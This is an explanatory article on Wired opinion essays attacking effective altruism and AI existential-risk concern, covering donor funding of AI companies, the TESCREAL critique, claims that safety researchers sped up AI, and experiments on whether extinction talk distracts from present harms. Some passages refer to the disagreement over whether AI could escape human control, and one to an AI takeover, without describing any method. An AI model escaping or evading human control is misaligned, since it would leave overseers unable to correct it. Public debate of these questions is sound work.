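# Wired's opinion essays against effective altruism and AI existential risk

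## What did Wired publish against effective altruism and AI existential risk?

Between November 2022 and March 2024, the American technology magazine Wired published several opinion essays by academics and AI researchers who object to effective altruism, to fears of an AI catastrophe, or to both. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Some of its wealthiest supporters have put large sums into work on the dangers of advanced AI, which is why the movement comes up in debates about AI.

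In the first essay, published on 30 November 2022, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru blamed effective altruism for a race to build harmful AI systems. On 9 December 2022, Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji wrote about the hype around language models and held the builders responsible for the damage. In April 2023, Sasha Luccioni opposed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI training. On 27 March 2024, the philosopher Leif Wenar attacked the way effective altruists reason about doing good, a subject that the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made topical. The following account of the essays' contents is based on reports by catalogues, scholars and commentators, and on the essayists' other publications.

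All four essays are guest opinion pieces and represent only their authors' views. Wired's own reporters have separately covered some of the same people. For example, Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* recommends a long June 2021 article by Tom Simonite on how Gebru and Google parted. None of the essays' claims are findings from Wired's news reporting on FTX or effective altruism.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

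Effective altruism took shape in Oxford around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Their Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011 and initially focused on global poverty, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of later work by Gebru. Some members practise earning to give, taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income.

Part of the movement then turned to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. On that view, existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, matter more than almost anything else. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, traces the term to Nick Bostrom, who coined it in 2002 for threats to humanity's chance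 of developing into something "posthuman". A year later, Bostrom made a utilitarian case for putting the reduction of such risks first.

The case rests on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10^58 digital people, minds that run on computers. If a project lowered the chance of extinction by one part in 10^48, it would save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. By this measure, the project would do more good than any malaria charity, however good the charity's evidence.

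Gebru has said that she first heard the argument in roughly this form more than ten years before she criticised it in public. An acquaintance told her that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous. But many people who fear AI do not rely on tiny chances. Globaia's digest mentions leading figures who put the probability of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20 percent or more. At anything near those odds, the danger to the eight billion people alive today is reason enough to worry, and objecting to calculations about vast future populations does not address most of the fear.

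### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety research deals mainly with severe harm from advanced systems, while AI ethics research deals mainly with the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, labour exploitation and disinformation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers as a network and finds that researchers connect mostly within their own field, with few, fragile links between the two. In the papers that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares, only the safety literature uses the vocabulary of catastrophic risk, while labour conditions and the environment feature far more in the ethics literature.

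Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warn against treating AI safety and AI ethics as opposing camps, since many researchers hold views from both and the two groups support many of the same policies. They trace the main disagreement to whether AI could escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while their critics in AI ethics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. Other disagreements follow from this one, including how money should be allocated and whether the other side is acting in good faith. The names also cause offence, because reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies.

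### Timnit Gebru before the essay

Gebru became known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. She co-founded the group Black in AI and co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and other colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it.

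MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) sets out the four risks in the draft. Training uses so much electricity and money that the benefits go to rich organisations, while climate change hits poor communities hardest. The training text is too large for anyone to audit, and it contains abuse and reflects the outlook of the countries that write most of the internet. Fluent output can fool people. The last risk is "misdirected research effort", because companies profit from models that manipulate language well and researchers therefore neglect models that might understand it, or that would do well with small and carefully chosen data. Two years later, Gebru also argued against effective altruism on the grounds of what money does to a research field.

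On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper fell below the company's standard for publication and that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it would not do. Gebru said that she had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she got back. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other supporters signed a letter of protest.

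Exactly a year later she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), meant to be independent of large technology companies. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as funders, and Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) puts the starting budget at $3.7 million. Gebru's own institute is therefore funded by philanthropy too. Her complaint is about whose priorities donors' money promotes in the field, and how much of that money there is.

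### The argument of November 2022

Gebru's Wired essay was titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". We Count's catalogue entry summarizes it as claiming that the movement has influenced the AI research agenda in a way that creates a race to develop harmful systems. Bristow and colleagues also cite it as arguing that talk of extinction distracts regulators and funders and helps harmful companies recruit. ChatGPT came out the day the essay appeared (Timcke, 2023, *Generative Language Models and Social Progress*), so Gebru was writing about what came before it. One of her examples was Galactica, a science model whose public demo Meta had withdrawn after three days, when users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense about eating crushed glass.

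The argument is a chain. Wealthy donors fund AI safety; their money shapes what researchers work on; that work feeds a race to build harmful systems; and marginalised people bear the cost. Gebru gave the links more detail in a 2023 talk with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, whose transcript appears as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

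The donors she named included Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, early backers of DeepMind, a laboratory whose declared goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. She also named Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who she said set out to make a fortune because effective altruists persuaded him to earn to give. She said he provided most of the money behind Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI executives started in 2021. According to Globaia's digest, Anthropic raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research.

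Gebru recalled that a decade earlier, the people who talked of AI doom were on the fringe and researchers could avoid them. Many in the field laughed at Musk's warnings. By 2023, she thought researchers had to either accept the ideas of the people warning of doom, because the money came from them, or deal with those people constantly. "They're actually preventing me from doing my job," she said.

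Gebru describes an AI race in which fear leads people to found competing companies. In her account, people alarmed by Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, including Musk, founded OpenAI the next year to make AGI beneficial. A group that thought OpenAI was not effective altruist enough then left to found Anthropic. In March 2023 Musk signed the letter asking for a pause and, Gebru said, announced a new AI company of his own the next day. She overstated the speed (Globaia's digest puts the founding of xAI three months after he signed), but the pattern she describes doesn't depend on the timing. In her view, the same people promise utopia and warn of apocalypse, and both lead them to start another AI lab.

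The people at the end of the chain include Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, some for as little as $1.32 an hour. Gebru also meant artists whose work companies take as training data without consent. Globaia's digest adds Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. Lesan's technology chief said investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, though the large models perform poorly in those languages.

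These harms are the best documented part of the argument. The causal links are less well supported, partly because Gebru uses "funding AI safety" to cover both grants for research into dangers and investment in companies that build models while promising to be careful. The $500 million for Anthropic was investment. It is also doubtful that a firm needs a philosophy of the far future to underpay its data workers. Gebru partly conceded this when she closed the talk by tracing the dangers to "very old ideas" of colonisation, centralised power and profit. On her account, effective altruism adds an excuse, because it lets a billionaire who exploits people today treat the exploitation as a small matter compared with saving humanity.

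### The paper with Torres

Musk and Thiel are not obviously effective altruists, but Gebru and Torres give their reason for counting the two men's money against the movement in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They treat seven overlapping movements as one, arguing that the same people fund them, attend their conferences and move among them. The acronym stands for transhumanism (the use of technology to re-engineer human beings), extropianism (an early libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that self-improving AI will transform history), cosmism (the hope of spreading through space and remaking the universe), rationalism (a community, centred on the website LessWrong, that trains its members to reason better), effective altruism and longtermism.

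Gebru and Torres argue that the whole TESCREAL family of ideologies descends from eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the evidence, which comes from the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics. Some of the descent is easy to document. Julian Huxley, who championed the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Gebru and Torres also argue that the eugenicists' contempt survives in a fixation on IQ and in approving citations of Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism.

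Bristow and colleagues cite critics who reply that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI disaster is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. This reply seems correct but incomplete. Disreputable origins give people reason to look hard at who sets the goals of AI research, but they have no bearing on whether an advanced system could escape control. Gebru and Torres grant that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views.

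The paper also makes an engineering argument that has nothing to do with eugenics. Engineers test a product against its intended use. A system meant to do any task under any circumstances has no specific intended use, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres recommend building "well-scoped" systems for defined jobs instead. Developers of general models have a partial answer, because they do test for particular dangers that they have specified in advance. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres, criticizes how those tests are chosen. It argues that fears of catastrophe have shaped the companies' safety frameworks, that the frameworks determine which tests get built, and that the tests influence which research can win funding and publication. This is the second link in the argument that the Wired essay made four years earlier, with a more specific mechanism.

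### Hype, accountability and the pause letter

Birhane and Raji's essay, "ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap", had a different target. According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary of the same title, it criticizes evangelists who present language models as extraordinary or even as resembling consciousness. Birhane and Raji call such talk a distraction from the ordinary ways in which the models fail and hurt people. They argue that these failures follow from the builders' choices and that the builders must answer for them. Like Gebru, they refuse to treat any of this technology as inevitable, but their argument does not depend on her claim about effective altruist money.

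In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation, published the open letter that Luccioni opposed. It called for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and it drew over 30,000 signatures. In an interview quoted in *That "Let's Pause AI" Letter is a Mess* (Birchler, 2023), Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the letter "essentially misdirection". She said it focused attention on hypothetical powers and proposed a vague remedy. She wanted companies to disclose more about training data and capabilities, and laws on where and when anyone may use the models. Bristow and colleagues list her Wired essay among the objections that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

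Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had a particular grievance because the letter cited their paper, "Stochastic Parrots", in its support. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter served the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major supporter of the institute.

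The charge of neglect is only partly fair, because the letter raised propaganda and job losses before nonhuman minds. Two other critics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, acknowledged this in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted that misinformation, safety and the effect on labour were real risks, but objected that the letter had misdescribed each one.

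## Did effective altruist money and ideas speed up the AI race?

### Who paid for the first AGI companies

Gebru's argument starts with investors, most of whom are on record. Peter Thiel was the first to invest in DeepMind, which was founded in 2010. According to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, he met the founders through Eliezer Yudkowsky, and was the lead donor to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had started MIRI in 2000 to bring AGI about sooner, but it turned to AGI's dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might wipe people out. Effective altruism didn't get its name until 2011, so DeepMind's first money came from an older circle of transhumanists and rationalists. Gebru and Torres put that circle in the same bundle as effective altruism, but its funding of DeepMind is little evidence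 of what effective altruism did.

OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion to it in 2015, though Campos and Schiff describe the pledge as a donation from Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others. The effective altruist contribution was a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the main funder of AI safety work. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion, more than thirty times the grant.

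Anthropic fits Gebru's account much better. Anthropic (2021) named Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds work on existential risk, as the lead investor in its first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune funds Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2022 Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million, and the other investors included his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. FTX's $500 million made up about 71 percent of the two rounds together, so Gebru was right that Bankman-Fried supplied most of the early funding.

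His stake did not stay with the movement. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* reports that after FTX went bankrupt, a judge allowed the estate to sell its 8 percent of the company. The estate agreed to sell two-thirds of it for $884 million. According to Unchained, the largest buyer was a company aligned with a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates, and the second largest was the trading firm Jane Street.

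Anthropic's first two funding rounds make up half of one percent of the total it has raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing, puts that total at $141 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026) reports that a later round raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The company has also promised to spend far more than it has raised. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

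Half of one percent understates how much the early money mattered, though. In early 2022 Anthropic had about 40 employees and ChatGPT did not exist. Anthropic had to survive its first two years before Amazon and Google could invest in it. Schmidt invested in the first round and Microsoft put a billion dollars into OpenAI, which suggests that Anthropic could have found other backers, but it is less clear that they would have invested half a billion dollars at that stage. So effective altruist money probably helped Anthropic a good deal in getting going as fast as it did. It mattered much less to OpenAI, and hardly at all to the size of the industry now.

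### What the money did to research

Gebru also claims that donors changed what researchers work on. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $330 million for work on AI risk, and Campos and Schiff think it is hard to overstate how much this did for the field. The money paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and independent researchers. The field had few degrees or credentials, so funders backed people without them. Researchers shared much of their work on web forums without formal peer review.

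*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how such a field holds together, looking at four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. Recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. Members then take the community's ideas into jobs at technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

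Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical computer science student who wants to learn about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. The student then takes a job building large language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues say this path approximates a real one. If many people have taken it, concern about catastrophe has led some people to work as engineers at AI companies, as well as leading others to criticize those companies.

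They also point to the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, which in 2022 funded organisations, media and research that spread these ideas outside the movement. The fund dissolved when FTX failed, but the community carried on. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on the study to describe a small group that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has an outsized influence on policy. As a remedy, it proposes making researchers publish enough for outsiders to check and challenge their claims.

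All this is good evidence that donors helped to build a field and gave it a common outlook. The evidence is thinner for Gebru's claim, which was about AI research more broadly. Ahmed and colleagues do not measure how many people would have worked on something else without the grants and career advice. They also don't study other communities, so they can't show whether AI ethics, which has its own foundations and institutes, developed very differently. $330 million spread over several years is about a third of what Microsoft put into OpenAI in a single investment. Campos and Schiff themselves describe power moving from non-profits and universities to industry after ChatGPT, because only the largest companies could afford the data, computers and salaries.

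### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

People in the AI safety community, who fear AI far more than Gebru does, make the best case for her charge that effective altruism sped up the AI race. They point mostly to what Anthropic's future founders did at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. When Anthropic introduced itself to investors in 2021, it listed GPT-3 and "Scaling Laws" among its team's earlier research.

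In January 2020, Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic reported that language models improve predictably as their builders increase the training data, the computing power, and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model. These regularities are called scaling laws. Anyone with enough money to build a bigger model could now estimate how much better it would be. The same group then built one, GPT-3. People in the field considered a few dozen chips a lot for training a model, and Amodei wanted to use ten thousand. According to the journalist Karen Hao, some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should do it as fast as possible and hold back the release, because a lead over careless competitors would give the safety researchers time to make the models safe. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as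 any comparable model before it, and the team published a paper on how it had built the model.

A technique that began as safety research also helped make language models commercial products. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others showed that a system could learn a goal without anyone writing it as a formula. People compared pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour, and it learned to do more of what they preferred. It needed human feedback on less than one percent of its interactions. Amodei wanted to try this on language models because people could discuss values with them, and that was one of his reasons for wanting bigger models. Applied to GPT models, the method also made them pleasant enough to use that a company could charge for them.

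In 2025 a critic within the safety community argued from these episodes that the group had been accelerating AI all along, whatever it intended. The critic guessed that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and assigned much of the responsibility to Amodei's circle. Hao's reporting is evidence against the usual defence, that someone else would have built the same thing at about the same time. Google had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT models run, yet Jeff Dean could not get its leaders to pool the company's computers for one giant model even after GPT-3. Chinese companies treated large language models as one more line of research. Google and the Chinese companies changed course only after ChatGPT. "Stochastic Parrots", which Gebru co-wrote, was among the warnings against ever larger models at the time.

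Defenders of the safety-minded companies have a better reply, which concedes that the companies sped up AI somewhat. They say that if everyone worried about AI had stayed away, people who did not care about the risk would have built the same systems later and with less caution. Some add that a delay could have been worse because chips keep improving. They argue that language models arriving ten years later would have had far more computing power available and would have become dangerous more abruptly, leaving less time to study them. Critics answer that ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in chips, which took away some of the extra time that an early start was supposed to provide.

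Hao's evidence makes a real delay plausible, but it does not show that the delay would have been long. People outside the safety community also share the responsibility. Alec Radford built GPT-1, Ilya Sutskever directed the work on scaling, and Altman raised the money. ChatGPT came out almost two years after Amodei's group had left. That timing also shows the weakness of the plan to build first and release later, because by then the people who had wanted to hold back could no longer decide what OpenAI released.

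Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI has caused a similar dispute. Some in the community say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI. Others reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere or a little sooner, and that the grant may have given some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. Campos and Schiff, who report both sides, doubt that such arguments can be settled, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. This kind of uncertainty led Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the safety community, to shut down one of its core programmes. It had serious concerns about whether the programme had done good or harm, given the opportunities it had offered to advance AI.

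It is unclear whether the worried companies are more careful. Their supporters contrast them with Meta, which they consider much less concerned about risk. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On his reading, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It will accept evaluators inside the company, but it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. This is close to the race Gebru described, though it doesn't support her suspicion that the fear is an excuse. People who sincerely believe they must be in front may speed up the race just as much.

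### How effective altruists answered Gebru

No leading safety researcher seems to have published a full reply to Gebru's Wired essay. Most responses came from ordinary effective altruists on the movement's own forums.

One reader rejected Gebru's account of motives but accepted a good part of her programme. The reader understood Gebru to be inferring that investors had co-opted safety research because some of them also funded it, and thought this inference was mistaken. But the reader found "Stochastic Parrots" persuasive about the harm to marginalised communities, and listed problems for effective altruists to work on: the carbon footprint of AI, propaganda, exploited data workers, unemployment, and the concentration of power in whichever organisations deploy AGI. The reader would not have missed large language models if companies had withdrawn them from the public and kept them as experiments.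 The reader thought the best way to prove Gebru wrong about effective altruism was to take up her concerns.

The reader has a point about the inference. A shared donor is a reason to look for a conflict of interest, but Gebru would still need to show that the conflict changed the findings. The objection doesn't affect the argument about acceleration, which works even if every donor and researcher meant well.

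Some of the people most afraid of extinction have come to share her view of engineering. They argue that if the safety community had insisted on well-scoped systems from the start, the world would now be safer from both catastrophe and the harms she worries about. Others in the community object that this would mean giving up their place at the leading companies, where they think practical safety work has to be done. They consider attacks on those companies dangerous too, because talented people who care about the risk might stay away.

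### Opposite charges in 2026

By late 2026, critics were making stronger versions of Gebru's complaint about effective altruism's closeness to industry. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its stock market listing to send billions of dollars to the movement. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead instead. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for increasingly giving its money to other effective altruists.

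In 2022, Gebru described donors who had paid to get an AI company started. If Torres is right about the billions, money now flows the other way, and the company's success would fund the donors' causes, possibly including groups whose job is to criticise AI companies. That conflict of interest is plainer than the one in Gebru's essay, and recognising it doesn't require a theory about anyone's ideology.

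Outsiders also have no easy way to restrain Anthropic from within. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial stake and which generally chooses a majority of the directors. The seven founders will jointly hold a share that gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body, but not one devoted to AI safety.

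The Trump administration was meanwhile attacking effective altruists for trying to restrain AI at all. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains the campaign as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to laws. The administration fears that a slowdown would let China gain ground and hurt a stock market that AI shares have pushed up. Trump had just rejected an international slowdown, despite warnings from Altman and Amodei. The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico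 poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

Both charges are partly true, though they seem to contradict each other. Effective altruists work at the leading companies, and many of them also want laws that would bind those companies. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's position as combining the two, since the company will keep pace with its rivals until a rule applies to everyone. Torres and Williams object to what the company does in the meantime, while the administration objects to the rule.

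The charges conflict when they are overstated. A movement that existed to serve the AI industry would have little reason to ask for limits on it, and if the movement were strong enough to make the American military obey it, it should have been able to get those limits. The events of September 2026 fit a weaker description. Members of the movement had helped found and staff companies that were racing each other, and neither they nor the executives who asked for a slowdown could get the government to order one.

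## Does concern about AI catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

The essays by Gebru, by Birhane and Raji, and by Luccioni all argue that talk of what AI might become takes attention away from what it already does. This distraction argument doesn't depend on Gebru's account of the AI race. Even if effective altruist money had never sped up AI development, fear of extinction could still crowd out work on biased algorithms or low pay for data workers.

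### Why there might be a trade-off

The simplest argument is that attention is finite, so time spent on extinction is taken from other problems. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes a stronger case based on how longtermists compare risks. AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks are serious, and that work on present and future harms could in theory help each other. But it argues that extinction outweighs any present harm in expected-value calculations, and that human rights fare even worse because dignity is hard to quantify. If funders and governments reason this way, they will put extinction ahead of present harms whenever the two compete, even if they mean well.

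AlgorithmWatch also explains why companies might like this arrangement. A company takes little commercial risk by worrying about superintelligence in public, because its profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if AI kills everyone. But rules against discrimination or heavy energy use would cost it money now.

The philosopher Huw Price makes a case for worrying about extinction that doesn't depend on counting future generations. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) answers a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. His principle is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, and *Challenger* carried seven people on its last flight. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per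 ten million flights, and Price suggests this as a crude upper limit on the risk to accept from a technology that could kill everyone. On his principle, people who want to set the danger aside bear the heavier burden of proof. He thinks both present harms and the risk of extinction need attention.

Price offers a good reason to give extinction some attention, but the distraction argument is about how much it should get. A regulator could accept his principle and still assign most of its staff to discrimination cases. Whether attention has moved away from present harms is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for the public, funders and researchers, and lawmakers.

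### The premises and their weak points

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the argument from critics' articles and interviews. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral assessment. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

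- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Political leaders aim their proposals at AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues test the premises by asking whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

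Funding for generative AI nearly octupled in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both this increase and the fear of AI catastrophe, which is probably right for total investment. They go too far when they say there is no evidence that the fear led to investment, because Tallinn's and Bankman-Fried's early investments in Anthropic look like examples. But they also point out that extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones, and this objection holds even if fear did bring in money.

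Executives signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to the power and resources they already had, and note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. They concede that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but say that companies in many industries do it.

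Their evidence about how companies steer debate is weaker. They note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and that Google took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted to advertise the danger. But the Gemini pictures embarrassed Google in front of its customers. The distraction argument is largely about people like underpaid labellers in Kenya, who put much less pressure on a brand.

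Swoboda and colleagues' example for politicians is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including its measures on present harms.

They answer the second premise by denying that attention is always zero-sum. They cite a 2023 analysis which found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as fear of extinction spread, and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving money. They accept that some choices conflict. Someone worried about present harms might prioritise removing bias and abuse from training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover might think this does little good. Overall, they judge the argument largely unsupported,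 which is reasonable, but steady funding is a weak reply to the critics. AI use grew enormously after ChatGPT, so funding for studying its harms could hold steady and still fall far behind the harms.

### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about the public directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments and preregistered them all, recording their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

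In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat, a second read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so participants in Study 2 rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. Participants in Study 3 answered all three questions.

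The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, in points on the scale. The adjusted P value measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change (β) | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
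| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less worried about present harms. Six of the seven estimated effects for immediate risks are positive, although only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. People also started out more concerned about the present. In Study 3, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones and more likely to do so, but rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

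The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as expected if the distraction argument is right. The difference was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests but narrowly missed the usual threshold afterwards (β = −0.42, adjusted P = 0.051). In Study 3, which had a larger sample, the estimate changed sign and was close to zero (β = 0.11). Participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated them all, but chance is still the most likely explanation for the drop in Study 2.

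This is good evidence about public concern, at least in the short run, but it is little evidence about whether concern over catastrophe diverts money, researchers or lawmaking. Participants can rate every risk highly, whereas foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time for debate. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. Participants also saw only five headlines, far less than people see in years of news coverage. The title of their article claims more than the experiments could show.

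### Money and researchers

Gebru's complaint was mostly about funders and the researchers who depend on them. AlgorithmWatch's evidence for it includes Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety, OpenAI's grants for making superhuman AI safe, and the Alignment Project, a British research programme backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, among others. AlgorithmWatch says research on existential risk receives a substantial share of the funding for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

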